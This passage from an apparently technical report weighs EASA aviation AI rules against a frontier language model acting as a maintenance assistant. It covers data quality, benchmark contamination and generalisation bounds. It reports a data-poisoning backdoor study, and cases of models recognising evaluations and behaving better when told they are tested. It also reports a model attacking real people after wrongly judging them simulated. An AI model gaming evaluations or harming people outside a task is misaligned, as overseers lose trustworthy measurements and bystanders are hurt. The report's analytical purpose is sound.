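The team's work on speech is its closest to language. The team tried four ways of turning recordings into vectors to measure how similar they were, but none of the vectors captured meaning. Text is easier in this respect because developers already have vectors that group documents by meaning. A supplier could use them to find clusters of real maintenance questions that its test set misses.

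Galibert and colleagues recommend using the ODD to specify data in advance and the trained model to reveal gaps afterwards. With a frontier model, different companies hold these two sources. The supplier of the mechanic's assistant can write an ODD for its product but usually can't inspect the model's activations. The model's developer can inspect them but has no ODD.

### Whether pretraining is supervised

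Pretraining has features of both supervised and unsupervised learning, and the permitted assurance level depends on which of the two an authority treats it as. The lack of human labels suggests unsupervised learning, but EASA's definitions also depend on the cost function. In supervised learning, the cost function measures the difference between the model's output and the label, as it does in next-token pretraining. In unsupervised learning, it only indicates whether the model has reached a stable solution. EASA accepts that the boundaries between these categories are not sharp and mentions semi-supervised learning, but it does not set a separate maximum assurance level for it.

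There is a decent case for classing next-token prediction as supervised learning. DM-02-SL requires labels to meet the applicant's quality requirements, but EASA allows automatic annotation. A program that copies the next token from the text is an automatic annotator that never makes a mistake, so on this reading a developer could satisfy the objective for trillions of labels with a line of code.

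EASA wants applicants to check labels because they are the "ground truth" for the model. A correct label in the runway set gives the position of the runway, which is what the product has to find, but a correct label in web text only gives the word that somebody wrote. If a forum post contains the wrong torque value, that value still counts as a correct label.

For approval purposes, pretraining is better treated as unsupervised. DM-02-UL would apply, and only the test set would need labels. Qualified mechanics could write and review answers to a few thousand questions, which is a normal amount of work for a safety project. However, the highest level EASA allows would drop from DAL C to DAL D.

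The later fine-tuning on example responses is supervised, but that seems insufficient to restore the higher ceiling. The examples are a tiny part of the training, and most of what the model has learned about hydraulics will have come from elsewhere. Fine-tuning also doesn't improve the immature generalisation bounds that partly explain the DAL D limit. An applicant would have some support for arguing otherwise, because EASA describes transfer learning, where someone retrains an existing model for a new task, as part of supervised learning. DM-02-SL should certainly apply to the example responses, which people can review.

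DAL C may still be possible for some functions. For unsupervised learning, EASA suggests that an applicant could label the data and train a supervised model that mirrors the original. Labelling the web is impractical, but a supplier could have a frontier model propose fault codes for 20,000 old maintenance reports, ask mechanics to correct them, and train a small classifier on the result. The classifier would be an ordinary supervised component, without the frontier model's ability to hold a conversation.

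The analysis above is hypothetical because the rules do not cover language models. EASA's November 2025 regulatory proposal is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, Unmanned Airspace reported.

### From crawl to training mix

The companies with the strongest models reveal little about their data, so the best evidence comes from open projects. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released a corpus called Dolma 3 with its Olmo 3 models. The full pool has about 9.3 trillion tokens, from which the developers drew a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 30,000 years to read the mix. About three quarters of it is web pages, and the rest is mainly scientific papers, computer code and mathematics.

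Such a corpus starts with a crawl. Most developers use snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies and publishes billions of web pages. Under DM-01, applicants should collect data in accordance with the ODD, but a crawler collects whatever pages it can find and is allowed to copy. Aircraft manufacturers keep most of their maintenance manuals behind customer logins, while enthusiasts' forums are open to everyone.

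Traceability is less of a problem. The crawler records each page's address and the date it copied the page. It can't record where the page's author got the information, but for data from outside sources, EASA lets the applicant treat a later stage as the origin if the applicant explains how the source was managed up to that point. A Common Crawl snapshot could plausibly be the origin, although the applicant could explain little of what happened to the data before then.

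Developers then filter the pages. Simple rules remove spam, menus and repeated lines, and a small classifier often scores what is left for quality. EASA warns that tools can introduce errors when they remove presumed outliers, and these filters could easily do so. A filter that favours encyclopaedia articles may discard a mechanic's note such as "HYD QTY LO, SVCD, OPS CK GOOD", but the assistant will have to read many such notes. Correcting spelling mistakes, which EASA lists as an example of data cleaning, is also a poor fit here, because a model that has never seen misspelled words may misread what hurried mechanics write.

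Next, developers remove exact and near duplicates so that the model doesn't train on thousands of copies of the same page. This usually improves the model. But two revisions of a maintenance bulletin may differ only in one torque value, and a program that removes near duplicates may keep the older revision.

The Dolma 3 team then trained many small models on different mixtures to decide how much of each kind of text to include. The goal was a capable model, so there is no reason to expect the proportions to match the questions that any group of users will ask.

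Many corpora also contain synthetic text. Language models generated 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, largely by rewriting web pages. EASA accepts synthetic data to fill gaps, but it has in mind sources such as simulators, which can calculate a runway's position exactly. A language model that rewrites a page can change a number without leaving any sign of the change.

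Compared with EASA's requirements, a well-documented web corpus does roughly as follows:

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format and integrity | Met | Ordinary file checks work at any size |
| Traceability since the crawl | Met | Developers can record each operation and run it again |
| Traceability before the crawl | Mostly fails | A web address rarely shows where a claim came from |
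| Accuracy | Met only statistically | Samples can estimate the error rate but can't find every error |
| Timeliness | Met only statistically | The date of the crawl doesn't show whether the content was current |
| Completeness | Fails | There is no ODD to cover |
| Representativeness | Fails | There is no intended application to match |

Independence between training and test data raises enough problems of its own to need separate treatment.

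The traceability results are encouraging because they show that the size of the dataset isn't the main obstacle. The Allen Institute publishes its data and its processing code. A commercial developer that keeps similar records could show them to an authority in confidence. But better record-keeping won't help with completeness or representativeness.

### When a few bad documents are enough

Checking a random sample would be an adequate way to meet the accuracy requirement if errors did harm in proportion to their number. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 documents chosen at random from a corpus of five billion and finds no serious errors. The reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of the documents contain serious errors, but that still allows for up to 1.5 million such documents.

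In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of data poisoning, the deliberate planting of errors in training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text containing planted documents, so that the models would produce nonsense whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A reviewer would have to sample about 60 million documents out of five billion to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 250.

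EASA's glossary illustrates data poisoning with an attacker who "massively" labels helicopters as aircraft in an image recogniser's training data. A reviewer would probably notice an attack on that scale. EASA also treats deliberate corruption as unauthorised changes to data sets, which good security can prevent. But the developer's own security doesn't stop an attacker from publishing poisoned documents on a website, where a crawler may collect them for training.

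The study doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt a frontier model. Its largest model was much smaller than today's best, and producing nonsense in response to a planted phrase is simpler than giving subtly wrong maintenance advice. It also didn't test accidental errors. But the planted phrase presumably worked so well because nothing else in the training data contradicted it, and the same might be true of an error about a rare part number. If only three pages on the web mention the part and all of them contain the same copied error, the model has no correct source to learn from.

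Tools that connect a model's output with its training text may help after an error is found. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens in seconds for long passages that match the output word for word. An investigator could use it to look for the source of a strangely worded instruction. A match doesn't prove that the page caused the answer, though, and a torque value on its own would match thousands of irrelevant pages. Influence functions estimate how the output would change if a given document had more weight in training. This is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but it takes a lot of computation and relies on approximations for large models.

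EASA's traceability objective is mostly about tracing a data set back to its sources, so neither tool is necessary to meet it. The tools would be more useful for investigating incidents, but they need access to the training data, which the supplier of the mechanic's assistant won't have.

### Whether breadth can replace representativeness

Defenders of frontier models can reasonably answer much of this by pointing to the breadth of the training data. A narrow model needs representative data because it may fail on anything unlike its training examples. Data from a large part of the web include nearly every style of question, every common misspelling and a great deal of physics and engineering. A model trained on them may well handle an unusual fault description better than one trained only on a perfectly representative set of fault reports. EASA itself allows developers of narrow models to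 train on conditions beyond those expected in service when this improves performance.

This is largely right about how to build a capable model, but broad data can also lead a model to give answers that are usually correct but wrong in a particular case. Most writing about hydraulics concerns cars, diggers and factory machines, which commonly use mineral oil or glycol-based fluids. Airliners mostly use phosphate-ester fluids, and the wrong fluid can damage the seals. More text about diggers won't help the model choose the right fluid for an airliner.

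The breadth of the training data is also weak evidence of how well a model will perform. EASA calls the assessment of completeness and representativeness a prerequisite for ensuring performance on unseen data. An authority can't work out from the trillions of tokens in a training set whether the model will get 2% or 10% of mechanics' questions wrong, but it can estimate this from a representative set of test questions. Breadth might therefore replace representativeness in the training data, but the test data would still need to be representative.

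EASA may not accept even that much. In its September 2026 paper, EASA wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Still, its rule for unsupervised learning already requires labels only for the test set, and requiring only the test set to be representative seems defensible at DAL D. The supplier would then need realistic test questions before the product enters service. Old fault reports could provide some, but people write differently to a chatbot than in a logbook, so the supplier would probably have to run a trial in which mechanics use the assistant and check every answer against the manual.

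## Independent test data and benchmark contamination

Realistic test questions are little use for measuring a model's performance if the model was trained on the answers. The supplier of the mechanic's assistant can write or collect its own questions, but it must also show that they are independent of the data used to develop the model, most of which the supplier has never seen.

### What EASA means by independence

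EASA wants the training, validation and test sets to meet the applicant's independence requirements (DM-06). Under its glossary definition, two data sets are independent when they share no data and have "a certain level of statistical independence". The glossary doesn't specify what level is enough.

Statistical independence matters even for the runway detector. A camera may record 30 images a second during an approach. If engineers put every tenth image in the test set and the rest in the training set, no image appears in both, but each test image is nearly identical to a training image taken a thirtieth of a second earlier. A network could then score well by memorizing the approach. Engineers can avoid this by keeping all the images from each flight, or better still from each airport, in one set.

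EASA requires more independent test data as criticality rises. For safety-related applications, DM-07-5 prohibits the test set from sharing any data point with the training or validation set. In a note under DA-04, EASA expects strict independence at higher criticality but suggests that low-criticality applications could have an acceptable ratio of common data. The two passages partly conflict, because an application can be safety-related and still have low criticality. An applicant who wants to rely on the note should probably get EASA's agreement first.

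Some overlap between training and test data can be harmless. Suppose a share c of the test questions leaked into training, the model answers all of them correctly, and they are otherwise no easier than the rest. If the measured error rate is m, the error rate on unseen questions is m/(1 − c). For a measured error rate of 10%, the rate on unseen questions is 10.5% if 5% of the questions leaked, which hardly matters for a minor function, but about 29% if 65% leaked.

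A test set can also lose its independence without any test data leaking into training, which is why EASA warns that another round of data collection or training may call for a new test set. If a team studies the snowy landing approaches that its model failed on and collects more images like them, it has tuned the model to the test, even though no test image entered the training set. The more the team learns from the results, the less independent the test set becomes, so a list of wrong answers does much more damage than a bare "fail".

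### Four ways to lose independence

EASA's wording covers some of the ways in which a frontier model's test can fail better than others.

| What goes wrong | Example with the mechanic's assistant | Does EASA's wording catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | A crawler copied a forum page with a test question and its answer | Yes, as a common data point |
| Paraphrases and translations | The forum has the same question in Spanish | Only as a lack of statistical independence, for which EASA sets no threshold |
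| Repeated tuning | The supplier rewrites the assistant's instructions until it passes | Yes for the supplier's own tuning, but probably not for the model developer's |
| Recognition of the test | The model consults the manual more carefully when a question looks like a test | Not as a lack of independence, though possibly as a lack of representativeness |

Even for exact copies, the rule depends on what counts as a data point. In the runway set, a data point is an image with its label. In web text, it could be a document, a sentence or a single next-token prediction. Suppose a test question asks for the torque on a pump's mounting bolts, and the training corpus included the manual page that gives it. The assistant is supposed to look up such values because the next revision of the manual may change them, but a model that has memorized the torque could pass without looking it up. The supplier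 can check for this by changing the value in a test copy of the manual and seeing whether the assistant still gives the old one.

Paraphrased test questions in training data are harder to find than exact copies and can inflate scores nearly as much. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions and raised its benchmark scores to the level of GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Filters that look for matching strings of words missed the reworded questions.

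Repeated tuning can inflate a score through selection alone. On a 500-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will typically score within about two points of that. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions whose errors are unrelated, it can expect the best one to score about 83%. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller.

Older evidence on tuning is fairly reassuring. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a widely used image recognition benchmark. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it but kept roughly the same ranking, and the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not years of tuning. But frontier developers can do more than select the models that score best. They can also generate thousands of practice problems in the style of a popular benchmark. The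 supplier cannot know whether they did, which is a good reason not to accept a developer's published scores as test evidence.

### The retirement of two coding benchmarks

The best-documented recent case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a resolved bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released new models.

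OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model remembered.

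*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), a September study, tested models for benchmark leakage. Each model received a problem's identification number and a few facts from the bug report, but no code, and human experts guided the questioning. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and could recall parts of the actual repair or the tests on more than 18%.

Some apparent recall may just be familiarity with a well-known project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites 2025 work by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench problems and up to 53% for files outside the benchmark. Recalling the text of a repair is much stronger evidence, so the 18% is probably the safer figure.

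OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that many problems were faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most commonly, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. Faults like these give a greater advantage to models that remember relevant details from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced the parameter.

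OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, where the same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those problems too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% are broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of these faulty problems rather than leaks.

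SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's preferred coding test for 18 months, and its successor for less than ten. Aircraft equipment often stays in service for decades, so an approval that relied on a public benchmark would soon depend on a test that the benchmark's own publisher no longer endorsed.

### How well contamination can be measured

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones and compare the scores. The data company Scale AI did this in 2024 for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the strongest lost very little. High scores on an old test can therefore reflect real ability even when its questions have probably leaked into the training data.

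Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports tests of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy fell when the researchers reworded the questions, and it fell most in the subjects with the most contamination. Rewording can make a question harder, but that wouldn't explain this pattern. One of the six models seemed to have absorbed the material without memorising its wording. For such a model, the paper recommends entirely new questions, since paraphrases won't reveal the contamination.

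Researchers can measure the effect of a leak exactly if they cause it themselves. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models whose training text included a known number of copies of a test set. One copy lowered their prediction error on the test below the "irreducible error", the lower limit for models of any size trained on clean text. The advantage from contamination shrank when the models had to write long answers or when the researchers made the models' outputs more random. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

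A supplier has fewer options because it can't search the training data. It could search the public web instead, but the MMLU study found that in science and engineering subjects this missed about 38 percentage points of the memorisation that the models' behaviour revealed. Some methods use the probability a model gives to each word of a test question, but most online services don't disclose these probabilities. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a method that needs even deeper access because it follows a model's predictions from layer to layer.

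*Cross-Context Verification* proposes a test that a supplier could run, which is to ask the model the same question in many separate sessions. If the model has memorized a solution, it should keep giving the same one, whereas reasoning should produce some variety. The test seems better suited to long programs than to maintenance questions, because a model that correctly reads a torque value from the manual will also give the same answer every time.

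Error rates for these methods are hard to establish because researchers can't tell when a detector is wrong unless they know what the model was trained on. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tested open models whose training data was known, and found that standard methods for telling whether a model had trained on a text did barely better than guessing in most settings.

The supplier could build a leak detector with a known false-alarm rate into the test. It would add, say, 40 multiple-choice questions with four options each and "correct" answers chosen at random. A model that hasn't seen the answer key should get about ten right. The chance of getting 20 or more is below one in a thousand, so a score that high would be strong evidence of a leak. A low score would be less informative, because some of the real questions could have leaked without the answer key.

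### When a model recognises the test

Even a secret test can mislead if the model can tell it from real work. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, so the measurements were accurate but didn't reflect the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model can learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it.

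The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published new findings on this in December 2026. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

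Anthropic's audit used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model acted on the possibility of a test, rather than only considering it. By that measure, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

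One small measurement of this effect comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% without it, 53% with it). peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single artificial environment with an unusually blunt hint. But if a safety test revealed that it was a test as clearly as that line did, an authority would see a rate about five times too low, even if no test questions had leaked.

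Models can also misjudge what is a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or better recognition of evaluations, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An authority would need to know which explanation is right, because only better training would make the models safer in service.

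If the mechanic's assistant recognizes that it is being tested, this should matter less in tests of knowledge. A model that doesn't know a torque value can't produce it just because it suspects a test. Recognition can distort the results more in tests of conduct, such as whether the assistant consults the manual every time or admits that it's unsure. The supplier should report the two kinds of result separately and place less weight on the conduct scores.

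EASA's independence rule does not cover this problem, but its requirement for representative data gives an authority a partial way to address it. A model can recognise a test only if the test inputs differ in some way from real ones. The supplier could train a classifier to distinguish its test questions from mechanics' real requests, much like the distribution discriminator that EASA describes for images. If the classifier did no better than chance, the model would probably have few cues for recognising the test, although a frontier model may detect some that a simpler classifier misses.

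### Keeping a test set clean, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to write the questions privately. OpenAI now favours this for its own evaluations but acknowledges that it takes a lot of resources. The workload looks manageable for one maintenance product. If a mechanic needs 30 minutes to write a question with its answer and a colleague needs 15 to check it, 2,000 questions take 1,500 hours, a little under one person's working year.

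Such a set satisfies the ban on common data points as long as it stays private. Keeping it private is difficult when the model runs on its developer's servers, because every test run sends the developer all the questions. The supplier would need a contract that forbids the developer from keeping or training on the questions, and some evidence that the developer complies.

Fault reports written after the model's training ended avoid much of this dependence on secrecy. They can't be in the training data if the developer gives the right end date for every stage of training. They also suit EASA's stated preference for real test data. But a fleet with 40 hydraulic faults a week would take 50 weeks to produce 2,000 reports, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model with one trained on later data. A smaller set of recent reports, plus privately written questions about rare faults,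 probably comes closest to meeting EASA's rule at a reasonable cost.

Language models can generate new questions much faster. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that does this for machine learning and finance. To check for contamination, the researchers hid one wrong option in each multiple-choice question and asked three frontier models to fill it in word for word. The models succeeded far less often than on existing benchmarks.

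However, EASA wouldn't accept a wholly generated test set for the mechanic's assistant. It accepts synthetic data only as a supplement, except for surrogate models, which approximate a more detailed simulation. A generated test set could also miss errors in practice, because the model that writes the questions learned from much the same web text as the model under test. Both may have learned the same mistake about hydraulic fluids and give the same wrong answer.

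A third party, such as a testing laboratory, could hold the questions and run the test. This would fit another of EASA's definitions of independence, which separates the people who develop something from those who evaluate it. The test set could also be reused more times. Suppose that each attempt has at most a 0.2% chance of passing an inadequate model and that the laboratory reveals only "pass" or "fail". If the supplier stops at the first pass, five attempts have at most a 1% chance in total of passing an inadequate model, because the supplier has learned nothing about the questions that it could tune to. EASA's wording does not rule this out, since it says only that a further iteration "may" invalidate the test set. But the supplier would need a second set of questions for its own use, because a "fail" alone would not show what to fix.

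Frequent model revisions don't always require new test questions. The same test set can be used on a new version if the model's developer never saw the questions or the results. The supplier needs new questions when it has studied the failures and changed its product in response, or when it suspects a leak. If that happened four times a year, writing 2,000 questions each time would take 6,000 hours a year, the full-time work of nearly four mechanics.

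None of these remedies stops a model from recognising a test. The supplier's best option is probably to score the assistant on mechanics' real, unedited requests during a supervised trial. The supplier could also run the same questions with and without a line announcing a test, as peralice did. A large difference in results would be a clear warning, but a small one would be only weakly reassuring, because the model may recognise the test without that line.

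## Generalisation bounds and robustness for models with billions of parameters

Even a clean test set covers only the questions in it. The supplier of the mechanic's assistant needs to show that the assistant will do about as well on new questions. EASA asks the applicant to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" for this under LM-04 and to check them against the test data under LM-14.

### The gap, the tolerance and the confidence

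EASA defines the generalisation gap G as the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. If the runway detector misplaces the runway in 2% of its training images and in 5% of the images it processes in service, the gap is 3 percentage points.

Nobody can measure the error in service beforehand, so a bound is a statement of probability:

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

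The tolerance ε is the largest gap the applicant will accept, and δ is the chance that the bound fails because the applicant was unlucky with its data. If δ is 0.001 and a thousand applicants each collected a data set in the same way, at most about one should have a gap larger than ε.

EASA's example of a bound builds on work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis from 1971:

G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

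Here n is the number of independent training examples and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of points for which the family can reproduce every possible yes/no labelling. Straight lines on a flat surface have a VC dimension of 3. A line can split three points in every possible way if they are not all in a row, but no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The bound tightens as n grows and loosens as d grows.

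Researchers call a bound vacuous when it rules out nothing of interest. An error rate can't exceed 100%, for example, so a bound of 100 points on the gap holds for any model. A vacuous bound passes LM-14 automatically. If an applicant promises a gap below 90 points and the gap on the test data is 3 points, the check succeeds, but the authority has learned nothing beyond the test result.

### A large language model in EASA's formula

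For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, an error can be defined as a wrong guess at the next token. If d equals the number of parameters and every token is an independent example, 2n/d is about 429 and its natural logarithm is 6.06. The bound is then √(7 × 10¹⁰ × 6.06 / (1.5 × 10¹³)), or about 0.17. The choice of δ hardly matters, because ln(1/δ) is only 6.9 for δ = 0.001, while d ln(2n/d) is about 424 billion.

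A gap of up to 17 points is large but not vacuous. However, both assumptions are too optimistic. For common types of neural network, the VC dimension grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of layers. With 80 layers, the bound rises to about 0.79, and including a further logarithmic factor would raise it more.

Tokens aren't independent either, since each one depends on the text before it. If the independent unit is a 1,000-token document, there are only 15 billion examples.

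| Case | d | n | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, tokens independent | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 0.17 |
| Same model, documents independent | 70 billion | 15 billion | None |
| Vision network | 1 million | 100,000 images | None |

In the last two rows, d is so much larger than n that the logarithm is negative and the formula would need the square root of a negative number, so it isn't valid there. A family of models that flexible might be able to fit any labels, so a good fit to the training data is not evidence that a model will perform well on new data.

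The vision network is about the size of model EASA had in mind, and this method fails for it too. The network would need 214 million images to match the language model's 0.17, and about 124 billion to bring the gap down to one point. So the method's failure isn't evidence against frontier models in particular.

EASA's MLEAP research project tried more than a dozen other bounds, with similar results. Galibert and colleagues report precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. They also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant who used them to choose between models could pick the worse one. According to EASA's slides on the project, a "naive application" of the bounds isn't enough to guarantee generalisation.

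### Bounds that reward compression

The VC formula gives a looser bound when training could have produced a wider range of models. Newer bounds depend only on the model that training produced, and they are tighter when that model has a shorter description.

The argument starts with a single model that someone fixed before seeing the data. On m independent examples, the chance that its true error exceeds its measured error by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). Training picks one model out of a vast number, though, and with enough candidates some will look good by luck. To allow for this, give each candidate h a prior probability P(h) before looking at the data, and let it use up a share δ · P(h) of the total chance of failure. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives:

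true error ≤ measured error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

The prior can favour simple models by halving a model's probability with each extra bit needed to describe it. A model that can be compressed to L bits then has a penalty of about L · ln 2 inside the root. Intuitively, a model much smaller than its training data can't have memorised most of it, so it must have found patterns. PAC-Bayes (PAC for "probably approximately correct") bounds extend this reasoning from single models to probability distributions over models.

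In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for pretrained language models, covering models with up to nearly a billion parameters. Because they treated whole documents as the examples, they had to compress the models so severely that the models generated ungrammatical text.

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens. They used the mathematics of martingales, which allows each step in a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. With far more examples to divide by, they could use models that others had compressed to two bits per parameter and that still wrote good text. Their bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models, on a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, were:

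| Model | Loss (bits per token) | Wrong next token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | at most 4.28 | at most 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | at most 4.51 | at most 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | at most 6.39 | at most 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the worst bound because it takes the most bits to describe. At two bits per parameter, it takes 140 billion bits, and the formula then gives a penalty of about 0.20. So roughly 20 of the 58 points come from the penalty that the guarantee requires.

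In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) made the main penalty in the bound shrink in proportion to bits per token. Previously it had shrunk only with the square root. They tested their bound on the open Pythia models, except the largest, a 12-billion-parameter model that didn't compress properly. In their worked example, a model has a training loss of 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and a generalisation gap of at most 1.8 nats, so its loss is guaranteed to be no more than 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing between about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats is like choosing between about 45. Random guessing would be choosing between 50,000.

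That example assumes 20 training tokens per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter model above was trained on 214 per parameter, and with the other numbers unchanged its gap would be about 0.36 nats. This estimate is probably optimistic, since models trained for that long tend to be harder to compress, but it suggests the size of frontier models won't make these bounds useless.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best generalisation bounds so far for billion-parameter models. Its method trains a student model on text that the student generates, while a teacher model, trained on real data, picks which samples the student should learn from. Anyone who has the student's starting point and the list of picks can rebuild the finished student. The list takes few bits because a pick adds bits only where the teacher's and student's predictions differ. For models trained on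 20 tokens per parameter, the list comes to about one bit per parameter, and the bound gets tighter as models grow.

An applicant would have trouble using this result. The bound covers only the student, so the developer would have to sell the student instead of the teacher. Calculating the bound also requires access to the training run and, in a typical set-up, about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The supplier of the mechanic's assistant lacks this access, so it would depend on the developer to calculate the bound.

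### What a bound on next-token loss leaves out

Even if a frontier developer did all this and handed over an excellent bound, it would be of little use to an aviation authority because it would bound the wrong quantity.

In a 300-token answer, a single token might give the torque for a bolt. If one model gives the correct value a probability of 90% and another gives it 1%, their losses on that token differ by ln 90, or about 4.5 nats. Averaged over the answer, that difference is only 0.015 nats per token. The optimistic gap of 0.36 nats is 24 times larger, so a bound that loose can't distinguish between the two models.

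The averages also cover different text from what the assistant will handle in use. The token-level bound of Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues holds only for contexts that appear in the data, with the next token drawn afresh, and nearly everything a mechanic types will be new. The assistant also builds on its own earlier words, so a mistake in step 2 of a procedure becomes part of the context for step 3. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they bound only the token-wise gap and that the quality of what a model generates may matter more.

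Later training can also make a model a better assistant but a worse predictor of web text. For this reason, the chat versions of LLaMA2 had looser bounds than the base models, although most people would prefer the chat versions for answering questions.

Next-token loss does seem to track general ability. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues found a 97.9% correlation between an estimate of the quantity they bound and average accuracy on other tasks. But a correlation across sizes of one old model family gives little information about the rare and dangerous errors that a safety assessment is mostly about.

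### Charging only for what changed

Similar mathematics gives more relevant guarantees when it starts from an already trained model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats the pretrained model as given, so the bound's complexity penalty covers only the parameter update from later training. The bound applies to reward on tasks that a program can check, which is closer to what a customer cares about if the reward measures the right thing. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses labelled examples to bound the error of models that grade other models' answers.

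The mechanic's assistant is a simpler case. The supplier can't change the model's parameters, but it can change the instructions it gives the model. Suppose it writes 1,000 versions of the instructions, tries them all on 2,000 labelled questions and keeps the best. If each version has a prior probability of 1/1,000, the formula gives a penalty of 5.9 points with δ = 0.001. With just one version, the penalty would have been 4.2 points, so choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 adds only 1.7 points.

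Free-form editing can carry a much larger penalty. If the supplier treated every 200-token sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000 as an equally likely instruction, the penalty would be 76 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this problem with more informative priors, which give more weight to instructions that are plausible to begin with. A supplier could do something similar by writing down its candidates before it looks at the questions.

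### EASA's fallback: a bound from the test set

If the supplier fixes everything before using the test set, there is only one candidate. Its prior probability is 1, so the complexity term disappears. EASA's fallback is essentially the same. It notes that applicants can obtain bounds during testing that don't depend on model complexity, but they then need a large test set as well as the training data.

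The bound now limits the difference between error on the test set and error in service. To limit it in both directions, the supplier needs:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 99.9% confidence, the number of independent test questions is as follows.

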